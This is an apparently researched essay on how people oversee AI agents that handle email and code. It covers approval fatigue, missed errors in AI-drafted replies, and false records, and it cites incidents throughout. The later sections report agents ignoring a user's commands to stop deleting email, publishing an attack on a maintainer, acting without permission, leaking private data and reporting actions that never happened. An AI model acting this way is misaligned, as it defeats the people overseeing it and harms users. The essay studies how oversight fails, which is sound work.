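Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look less often at the things that seldom fail. Even a person who divides it perfectly will miss failures that happen between looks. To prove complacency, a researcher would therefore have to show that the person looked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's further point that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

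The simulator experiment is open to this objection. The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. People who neglected the gauges were partly doing as they were told. But the group with variable automation had the same instructions and caught far more failures, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other tasks. The constant group could apparently have watched the gauges better without doing much worse on the other tasks.

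*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind and how much is lost by departing from it. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently, as the complacency account would predict. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. Perhaps they were still learning to do three tasks at once.

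In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposes dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from a job along a railway line that was still open to trains. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. Similarly, the translator might stop reading drafts because she has come to believe that the agent doesn't make mistakes. Or she might know that it makes one a week and have decided to accept that, which could be sensible.

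### What a check is worth

Whether it is sensible depends on what an error costs her. Checking pays for itself when an uncaught error costs more than

time per check ÷ (share of replies that are wrong × share of errors a check catches)

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches 60 per cent of errors, and one reply in 200 is wrong. She then has to read about 333 replies for each error she catches, so the threshold is 20 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or about 6,700 seconds (1 hour 51 minutes).

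| Replies that are wrong | Errors a check catches | Replies read per error caught | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 60% | 333 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | 30% | 667 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 60% | 3,333 | 18 hours 31 minutes |

Many errors in routine mail take far less than two hours to fix. If the agent puts the wrong order number on an invoice, the accounts department writes back and she corrects it in ten minutes. If the agent is wrong only once in 2,000 replies, reading every reply makes sense only if the average error would take up more than two working days of her time. On these numbers, it is good judgment to check a better agent less.

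But some errors take up far more time than others. Suppose 45 of the year's 48 errors each take ten minutes of her time and the other three each take 30 hours, because she has to work through weekends or loses a client. The average error then takes just over two hours, so reading every reply would barely be worthwhile. She would spend about 53 hours reading 9,600 replies and save about 58.

She could do much better by reading only the 20% of replies that accept work or agree to dates, if the three serious errors all fall among them. That takes about 11 hours a year and saves 54 hours. Reading the rest would take another 43 hours and save four and a half. This only works if she can tell in advance where the serious errors will be, and she would miss a print date in the last line of a thank-you note.

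The formula also treats the 60 per cent catch rate as fixed, although reading the replies helps her maintain the knowledge she needs to check them. If she stops, and after six months a check catches only 30 per cent of errors, the threshold doubles, as the table's second row shows. Checking is then less worthwhile because she stopped doing it. She could make a reasonable decision every week and still end up unable to supervise the agent when she needs to.

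Mitchell and colleagues argue that this happens with AI agents generally, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies heavily on research about other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how fast the decline would be for someone handling email.

Reading replies also has a direct benefit. If what she learns from each one saves her an average of five seconds later, a check takes a net 15 seconds, and the threshold falls to about 1 hour 23 minutes. The five seconds is a guess. Most replies surely save her no time, but one that reminds her of a forgotten deadline could save her hours.

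### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Programmers have the most experience of supervising AI agents, and their agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

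Neither figure shows that anyone was careless. Even if the translator judged every draft perfectly, she would approve 99.5 per cent of them. Most of the programmers' requests were probably safe too, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The same Anthropic article describes an experiment that is more informative because it measured how often people missed a real danger. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

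The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people might do better with their own files. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click quickly could have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic also used the results to support a change to its product, in which an automated check now approves most actions. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but notes that the check still let 11 per cent through.

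Even so, a catch rate of 5 per cent is very low. At that rate, the translator would have to read 4,000 replies to catch one error, and checking would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error took up at least 22 hours of her time.

Some people approve requests without thinking because the requests contain little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people often don't understand permission requests and pay less attention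 to repeated warnings.

This supports Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming the operator for bad design. A draft email is much easier to judge than a command because the translator can read all of it, but it has some of the same weakness. A draft that reads "Tuesday is fine" shows her exactly what the agent will send but gives her no information about the museum catalogue.

People who review finished code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved a growing share of the changes proposed by AI programming agents. The share rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. Among reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent, it rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for each of the three agents compared. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, rather than that one agent had improved. But all the agents may have improved at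 once, and the paper warns that it has too little data for a proper comparison.

### Less careful or more selective?

Experienced users let their agents act without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this figure rises above 40 per cent by about the 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and let the agent work until something needs their attention.

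That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start, and they probably give the agent harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the rise less weight, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

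People's refusals are better evidence of selectivity. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans it presents. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and people may reject a good one because they want something else. Still, they would not reject so many plans if they had stopped paying attention altogether.

Approving less carefully and intervening more selectively both lead to fewer checks, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting approvals. They differ in which errors get through. If the translator has become selective, she may pass a wrong order number but will still catch a wrong delivery date, which she will miss if she has become careless. The same person can be selective about plans and careless about routine requests, and the programmers' figures suggest that many are. To find out which is true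 of people who approve email, researchers have to give them drafts with known errors and see which ones they catch.

People who intervene selectively also need something to prompt them. A programmer watching an agent work may see it take a strange step and stop it. The translator can follow a rule to read every reply that accepts work, no matter how little she remembers. But to step in whenever something looks odd, she has to see the replies and know enough about her week to recognize an odd one.

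She may also stop seeing them without deciding to. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The automated check would probably allow the agent to accept a rush job on a day that looks free in the calendar.

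## How often do people catch errors in replies written for them?

Reading a draft protects the translator only if she recognises the mistakes in it. The figure used above for the share of errors a check catches, 60 per cent, was a guess. The best evidence comes from doctors answering patients' messages on secure websites called patient portals, where a wrong answer can kill someone. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They typically use draft-and-approve, in which the AI drafts a reply and the doctor edits it, discards it or sends it as it is.

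### Four wrong drafts out of eighteen

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. The physicians reviewed each draft and could edit it before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors, including a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

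The other error concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four errors. Even so, 90 per cent agreed the drafts were trustworthy and 75 per cent agreed they were safe to use.

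Of the 20 physicians, between 35 and 45 per cent sent each erroneous draft unedited, and at least 65 per cent missed each error. At least four must therefore have edited each wrong draft and left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that someone checked the draft. The translator might make the greeting in a reply warmer without checking the date.

If she caught errors at the same rate as these physicians, she would catch 16 of her agent's 48 errors a year by reading every draft. At 20 seconds a draft, reading them all would save her time only if the average uncaught error took up more than 3 hours 20 minutes of her time.

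Her own rate could easily be different. The study was small, with twenty physicians and four errors, and four other errors might have been easier to spot. More than a fifth of the study's drafts were wrong, compared with one in 200 of hers, and people tend to check less when a system is more reliable. But the patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have taken less care than they would at work, and a two-line email about an invoice is much easier to judge than a description of symptoms.

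Neither account of the study mentions a group of physicians who wrote their replies unaided, so we can't tell how many errors the drafts caused. A tired doctor writing unaided might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

### Doctors who wrote without help

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer without AI, another edited an AI draft, and a third told the AI what to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers without knowing how each was written.

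| How doctors answered | Harmful ratings, out of 144 answers | Average time per answer | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 14 | 52 seconds | 90 characters |
| Editing an AI draft | 7 | 28 seconds | 335 characters |
| Telling the AI what to change | 5 | 46 seconds | 352 characters |

The unaided answers were the least accurate, the least complete and the most often harmful. A reviewer can therefore miss many of an agent's errors and still send better replies than before. Suppose the translator used to make 40 mistakes a year in her routine mail. If her agent makes 48 and she catches a third of them, 32 reach her clients, eight fewer than before.

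However, the comparison may make the drafts look better than they are. The doctors' own answers were only about a sentence long, and colleagues may have marked them down for what they left out. The questions were also general ones that any eye doctor could answer without knowing the patient, and language models are well suited to such questions.

The doctors edited 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. The average times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone. They disagreed with the advice in some of those drafts. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

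This doctor noticed the difference but let it pass. The translator might do the same if her agent offered a client delivery in three days when she would have offered four. After a few dozen such approvals, three days could become her usual turnaround without her ever deciding on it. Another doctor worried about this kind of drift, saying that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking".

### Why doctors discard most drafts

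Outside the laboratory, doctors don't use most of the drafts they get. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies, seven of them in working clinics. Clinicians generally liked having the drafts, but average use was no higher than 20 per cent in the pilots that measured it. A larger study followed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024 and also found use of about 20 per cent, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

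Clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the AI draft in 58 per cent of 919 replies, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. But only about a quarter of all the replies contained more than a tenth of the suggested text.

People who discard four drafts in five are clearly not approving every draft. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, which also suggests that they were reading the drafts. Their caution is justified, because in another of the reviewed studies about 7 per cent of AI drafts answering invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

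But a low rate of use doesn't show that doctors are good at finding errors. They also complained about the drafts' tone, relevance and length, and a doctor who rejects a draft for being too long avoids any errors in it without having noticed them. All seven clinics used GPT-4, which is now an old model, but the problem persists with newer ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison based on 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, in which drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models often differed from what clinicians would have written.

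This kind of rejection protects the translator less. Her agent's replies are short, polite and nearly always right, so she has little reason to discard one and start again.

### Which errors get through

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whether clinicians discard the drafts with more errors. A language model checked drafted replies to 1,570 messages from Stanford's clinics for 59 types of error. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used, and 0.69 in the 1,438 they had discarded.

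Clinicians tend to reject the worse drafts. They were best at avoiding drafts with conspicuous faults, such as a partly unanswered question, information about the wrong patient, or the wrong name in the greeting. A few subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used than in those they rejected. These included failing to refer an urgent case, not telling the patient which symptoms mean they should come back, and not considering other possible diagnoses.

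The increases were only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, and with just 132 used drafts, one or two messages could account for them. The language model also identified errors unreliably. On 100 messages that a physician reviewed independently, it matched the physician's exact list of errors only half the time, and it found errors in 36 drafts while the physician found them in 57. It also assessed the drafts as the AI first wrote them, so clinicians may have corrected some errors before sending.

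The fall from 0.69 to 0.27 is large enough to be convincing despite most of these doubts. This evidence alone gives weaker support for the claim that subtle omissions are harder to catch, but the claim fits what happened with the diabetic child, and there is a good reason to expect it.

### Why omissions are harder to see

To notice an error of omission, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Chen and colleagues point out that a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's question and apply some other checklist unprompted. The translator can at least compare a wrong date with her calendar. But if the agent writes "Glad it reached you" to a client who also asked whether she is free in June, the reply looks complete, and she can discover the unanswered question only by opening the client's message.

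O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed AI systems that listen to medical appointments and write the notes. They conclude that omissions, which made up most of the errors, may be particularly hard for reviewers to identify. Reported rates suggest that the systems invented about 1.5 per cent of the sentences in their notes and left out about 3.5 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. But 44 per cent of the inventions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions.

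People leave things out too, and when researchers compared AI directly with clinicians, the AI was less likely to do so but more likely to invent information or add unnecessary detail. An agent that reads every message in full may therefore leave out less than the translator did, even if she finds it hard to notice what is missing.

Human review can also work very well. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Speech recognition often puts an odd word in an otherwise sensible sentence, which is probably easier to spot than a language model's fluent mistakes.

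### Replies that gave away secrets

A reply can also be wrong because it tells the recipient too much. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people notice this, using models that are now several generations old. They asked 300 people in the United States to imagine writing a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work or a friend's question about a job. Each person read background material that included things they ought to keep to themselves, then wrote their own message.

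Participants then saw an agent's version, which always included the sensitive details. The reply about the job, for instance, revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants said whether they preferred their own version or the agent's, or thought both were good. The researchers mentioned privacy only afterwards, and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each detail.

Forty-eight per cent of participants preferred the agent's version or liked both, and only 28 per cent chose their own version and gave privacy as a reason. In their own messages, participants disclosed 15.7 per cent of the details that they later rated as harmful. If everyone had sent the version they preferred, that figure would have risen to 38.4 per cent. It would have reached 55 per cent if those who liked both had sent the agent's version, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent that sends its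 draft unless someone objects.

Many participants explained their choices by the agent's tone or catchy wording, so they had read the message but judged it on those qualities rather than its accuracy. Almost two thirds said they would want to review an agent's reply before it went out, but they often did not reject this one after reviewing it.

The experiment probably overstates the problem in some ways. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose replies that leaked everything, and people may guard an invented company's secrets less closely than their own. Participants also rated the harm after the researchers had pointed it out, when it was easier to see. But they had just written a reply themselves and could compare the two, an advantage the translator lacks because she approves drafts to avoid writing her own.

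### Checking the wrong thing

Two experiments from 2026 studied people checking an agent's work on tasks other than correspondence. Both recorded how people checked the work, which the studies of doctors mostly did not.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a silent error, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

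Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there were results, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed to fix an error, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but much of this checking could not have revealed the error. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the total was not zero.

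| Stage of checking | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other means, including reading the code directly. They most often failed by checking something unrelated to the error. The translator could do the same by carefully confirming the client's name, the word count and the fee in a reply where only the date is wrong. In five cases, people had evidence of the error on the screen but misread it.

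People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding an error creates extra work, so this difference doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped people catch the errors they missed. The errors also varied greatly in difficulty. People fixed 75 per cent of those in the task about charges but only 8 per cent in another task, so the overall rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

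*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which an agent that carries out tasks on the web added side dishes to a user's pizza order. The user read in the agent's log that three items were in the basket and believed it, but there were only two.

The researchers then designed a display to make such errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant step or screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used the new display for some tasks and the ordinary record of the agent's steps for others. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

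People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from no longer rejecting right ones. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

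One likely reason is that the display repeated the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. This is another example of the dependence problem. With only 12 people, the study can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy, but it shows that a display can make checking quicker without making it noticeably more accurate.

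The three experiments that counted hidden errors produced these results:

| Study | What people checked | Share with a hidden error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Draft replies to patients | 4 in 18 | About 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Computer code | 1 in 3 | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers found on the web | 1 in 2 | 54% |

People caught more errors where errors were more common, as research on complacency would predict, but the tasks differ too much for this to be evidence of complacency. In the last two experiments, people also spent several minutes on each item. If the translator spends 20 seconds on each draft and one draft in 200 contains an error, she should not expect to catch 60 per cent of the errors unless they are much easier to see than those in the experiments.

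### What the reviewers had in front of them

In all of these experiments, people had most of what they needed to recognise the errors. The parent's message described the child's symptoms, and any primary care physician knows what those symptoms can mean. The programmers could reopen the list of requirements at any time. The people checking the web agent could search the web themselves, and those who approved a message that leaked a secret had read the background material minutes earlier.

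The missed errors are therefore good evidence of inattention, if inattention includes more than failing to look. Some people skimmed, while others studied the wrong part, judged the style instead of the content, or saw a problem and decided it was too small to fix. They could do any of these things without having lost track of their own affairs, just as a translator who remembered every detail of her week could still approve a wrong date.

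For the same reason, these experiments can't show what happens when people lose background knowledge, such as the museum's call about Tuesday. If the translator remembers the necessary fact half of the time, and spots half of the errors when she does remember, she will catch only a quarter of the errors that depend on such facts.

There are hints in the studies of doctors that background knowledge matters. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, doctors corrected drafts using knowledge of their own hospital and patients. They replaced the name of one type of operation with the one their patients would have, and one doctor pointed out that advice about swimming should depend on whether the patient lives in a village or a city. At Stanford, the physician who reviewed the 100 drafts flagged many more breaches of the clinics' working procedures than the language model did. Chen and colleagues think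 this is because staff often know procedures that nobody has written down.

Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent errors than beginners did, 57 per cent compared with 17 per cent, although one group had only six people and the other seven. But knowing Python is more like the translator's ability to write a good letter than her knowledge of what she has promised this week.

None of these studies compared people who answered their own messages with people who had delegated them for months. To measure how delegation affects error detection, researchers would need both groups to review drafts about their own affairs. Some drafts should contain errors that anyone could find by reading the incoming message, and others errors that only someone who knew about an earlier promise or phone call could recognise. If the people who had delegated did worse only on the errors that required earlier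 knowledge, lost awareness would probably be the cause. If they did equally badly on both, they had probably just stopped reading carefully.

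## Can a person notice the agent's mistake weeks later?

The translator can still notice a mistake weeks after missing it, because the agent's reply stays in her sent folder. For example, the agent might give a client sixty days to pay instead of her usual thirty. Three weeks later, she might open the thread to look for something else and notice the wrong payment term.

She can recognise the mistake only if it conflicts with something she remembers or expects. She might remember that this client took seven weeks to pay in the spring, or know that she never gives anyone more than thirty days. Having no memory of agreeing to sixty days isn't enough, because she didn't write the reply and remembers few of the agent's other replies either. She may assume that the sixty days were her own idea, as participants in *The AI Memory Gap* often did with a chatbot's suggestions.

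### The added word

In 2019, Risko and colleagues tested whether people notice a false entry in their own records. In the first experiment, 72 students listened to four lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each list into a computer file. After each list, the screen went blank and they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. They then got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard and rated how sure they were of each. While the students counted after the fourth list, an experimenter secretly added a word to the top or middle of the file.

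All 72 students copied out the added word. That doesn't prove they believed it, since they had nothing to lose by copying it and 19 of them gave it a confidence of zero. But when the word was in the middle, students were 79 per cent sure on average that they had heard it, compared with 89 per cent for the real words. The experimenters then told them that the list might contain an added word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28 per cent could when it was in the middle, and 53 per cent when it came first, compared with about 5 per cent expected from guessing.

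In the second experiment, 40 students did the same task and then took a surprise test without the file. Sixty per cent of them falsely remembered that the added word had been on the list. They also said that 66 per cent of the words they had really heard were on the list, but only 2.5 per cent of words that were new to them.

Similarly, if an agent enters the wrong deadline in the translator's calendar, she may later remember it as the date the client gave her, and her memory would then not help her notice the mistake.

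The third experiment, with 120 students, showed how much the file influenced them. When they judged the words one at a time with the file in view, about 78 per cent accepted the added word. Later, without the file, 45 to 50 per cent still accepted it, compared with 70 per cent for real words. They accepted words that had never been in the file only about 4 per cent of the time.

Students who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about half a second longer than students judging a real word in the same place, although the evidence for this difference was not strong. They may have found the word slightly odd but accepted it anyway. Risko and colleagues suggest that people who store information in a file expect to forget some of it, so an unfamiliar entry doesn't alarm them.

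### What a warning does

People do better once they know that a record can be wrong. *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments. In the first, the experimenters added a word to two lists in a row and told the students about the first addition before they started the second list. The second experiment repeated this online and added a comparison group that got no warning. In the third, the experimenters told half the participants that they would not have the file during the test, then gave it to them anyway.

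| What people learned | Accepted the added word without knowing this | Accepted it after learning this |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had altered their previous list (32 students) | 94% | 72% |
| Someone had altered their previous list (80 people online) | 78% | 41% |
| They would have to manage without the file (160 people online, half of whom learned this) | 66% | 44% |

Acceptance in the second experiment's comparison group fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. The warnings had little or no effect on belief in the real words in all three experiments. People had become better at telling false entries from true ones, rather than more suspicious of the whole file.

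In the third experiment, people who expected to lose the file probably tried harder to learn the list, so they could compare the file with what they remembered when it came back. Pereira and colleagues say the file's unexpected return may also have made these people suspicious.

In the second experiment, the people who noticed the first added word had been more cautious from the start. They had left out about 20 per cent of the real words on earlier lists, compared with 7 per cent for those who did not notice it. A translator who was this cautious would catch more of the agent's mistakes, but she would also spend time questioning replies that were right.

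When the translator discovers one of the agent's mistakes, she gets a warning much like the one in these experiments. But participants saw the next false entry within minutes, while she may have to read 199 correct replies before the next wrong one. The experiments don't show how long suspicion lasts.

### From word lists to a sent folder

A list of unrelated words is a poor model of a mailbox, because a word added to a student's list, such as "couch", contradicts nothing the student knows. If the translator remembers the museum's phone call, she has a better chance than the student of noticing the error, because a promise to deliver on Tuesday contradicts the call.

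The translator's task is harder in other ways. The students had typed every real word less than a minute or so before they saw the file again, so an unfamiliar word was a useful clue. She typed none of the agent's replies, and weeks may have passed. Risko and colleagues expect that people are even easier to fool in everyday life because the delays are longer. She would probably do better than the students at noticing mistakes that contradict something she knows well, and worse with the rest.

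The experimenters also falsified the record, whereas a sent folder normally shows exactly what the agent sent. If the agent mistakenly accepts the job for Tuesday, the folder contains an accurate copy of that reply. The experiments therefore apply best to what the agent writes for the translator herself, such as calendar entries, notes and summaries. She can check a false calendar entry against the client's email, if she thinks to.

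### Who finds out first

Other people may discover a mistake before the translator does, depending on what kind of mistake it is.

| Kind of error | Who is best placed to recognise it | Why the principal may not hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact, such as an old order number | A recipient who knows the right one | Other recipients believe it and act on it |
| An unwanted commitment | The principal | The recipient is happy with the answer |
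| A disclosure | The recipient | The recipient is embarrassed, or gains by keeping quiet |
| A message never passed on | The sender, who gets no answer | The sender assumes the principal isn't interested |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. It defines agents broadly, and in nearly two thirds of the incidents the user took part in each step, as with a chatbot. An outsider can catch a wrong fact, as happened in one case where the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department for A$440,000. An academic outside the firm found after publication that the report contained invented references.

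Recipients who don't know the right answer can't help in this way. An AI support agent for the programming tool Cursor that signed its replies "Sam" told customers that a login fault was caused by a rule limiting each of them to one device. There was no such rule, but customers took the reply as official and complained in public. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

An unwanted commitment is harder for an outsider to spot. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Meta's Muse gave a buyer on Facebook Marketplace the seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The buyer had an address and an appointment, so had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake. The translator's client would also be happy with sixty days to pay and have no obvious reason to question it.

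When an agent discloses private information by mistake, the recipient often finds out before the person who uses the agent. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells an account that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave in Business Insider. Mac set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts each month and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a company channel called "Exec-team".

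Mac's head of product noticed first and messaged him. He thought Mac had meant to post the company's bank balance, so he saw that something was wrong but misidentified the problem. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that Mac's agents shared one cloud computer. Heaton adds that Mac had connected the company's chat system to one of his agents, which gave the others access too.

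Mac heard about the leak because the colleague who saw it had good reason to tell him. If the translator's agent told one client what another client pays, that client could use the figure to negotiate a lower price without ever mentioning it.

A person is least likely to discover a message that the agent never passed on. Suppose an old client asks a translator whether she is free in the spring, and her agent files the message as a newsletter. The client waits a week and hires someone else. The translator doesn't know that the client wrote, and the client knows only that she didn't answer.

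Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent began deleting a Meta employee's email in bulk. She was watching, but the agent ignored her commands to stop and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer. If she had been asleep, the senders might have been the only people who could tell her what some of those messages contained.

Someone who discovers a mistake also needs to know whom to tell. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, describes how an AI agent published an attack on his character after he rejected its code. No one knew who owned the agent when he wrote about the attack, though the owner later came forward. The translator's clients can more easily find the person responsible, because her name is on the email.

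### Mistakes that nobody reports

In 152 of the 695 incidents, or 22 per cent, nobody noticed the failure before it affected other people or later actions. The translator can't use this figure to estimate how many of her agent's mistakes will stay hidden, because someone must discover a failure before it can enter a database. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unnoticed failures rarely appear there, and the count would not include the old client who hired someone else.

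In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, including taking consequential actions without asking and reporting actions that never happened. They then asked 73 people who often delegate work to agents to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific example of one of these failures.

Participants then read short scenarios, each illustrating one kind of failure, and said whether anything similar had happened to them. Every kind had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it without prompting. People seem to forget many of their agents' failures until something reminds them, which could make an agent seem more reliable than it is.

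Participants also tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. If the participants are right, the translator will mostly catch trivial mistakes, and the number she catches will be a poor measure of the damage she has prevented.

However, these ratings are opinions, and many people were rating failures they had never experienced. They may have judged a failure serious partly because they imagined it going unnoticed. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and most worked in software or research. Mittal and colleagues found that people considered exposure of private information among the most serious failures, but only one of its 14 raters had experienced it. Such exposure may be rare, or some of the other 13 may never have found out.

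### Good replies that the principal would not have sent

People can also regret what an agent did when nothing was wrong with the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Students regretted that the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result as successful. The researchers call this delegation regret.

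On scales from 1 to 5, students' trust in the agent was lowest for emailing a professor (3.10), and their wish to approve its actions was highest (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not reduce trust in the same way, apparently because students could verify the result. They seemed to care most about actions that they could not undo and that other people would see.

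For the translator, such a reply might tell a client that she is "happy to help at weekends". The sentence is polite, the client is pleased and no record contradicts it, so only she can object. She can do that only if she sees the reply and still knows that she keeps her weekends free. The students saw the agent's actions within minutes, in sessions of about 45 minutes using a test email account. The study therefore can't show whether, three weeks later, they would have objected to the reply or accepted it as something they might have said.

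None of the studies discussed so far followed people who used a message agent for weeks and then tested what they knew about their own affairs. Mittal and colleagues relied on people's memories and imagined scenarios, and the trial of Microsoft's Copilot did not test what workers knew.

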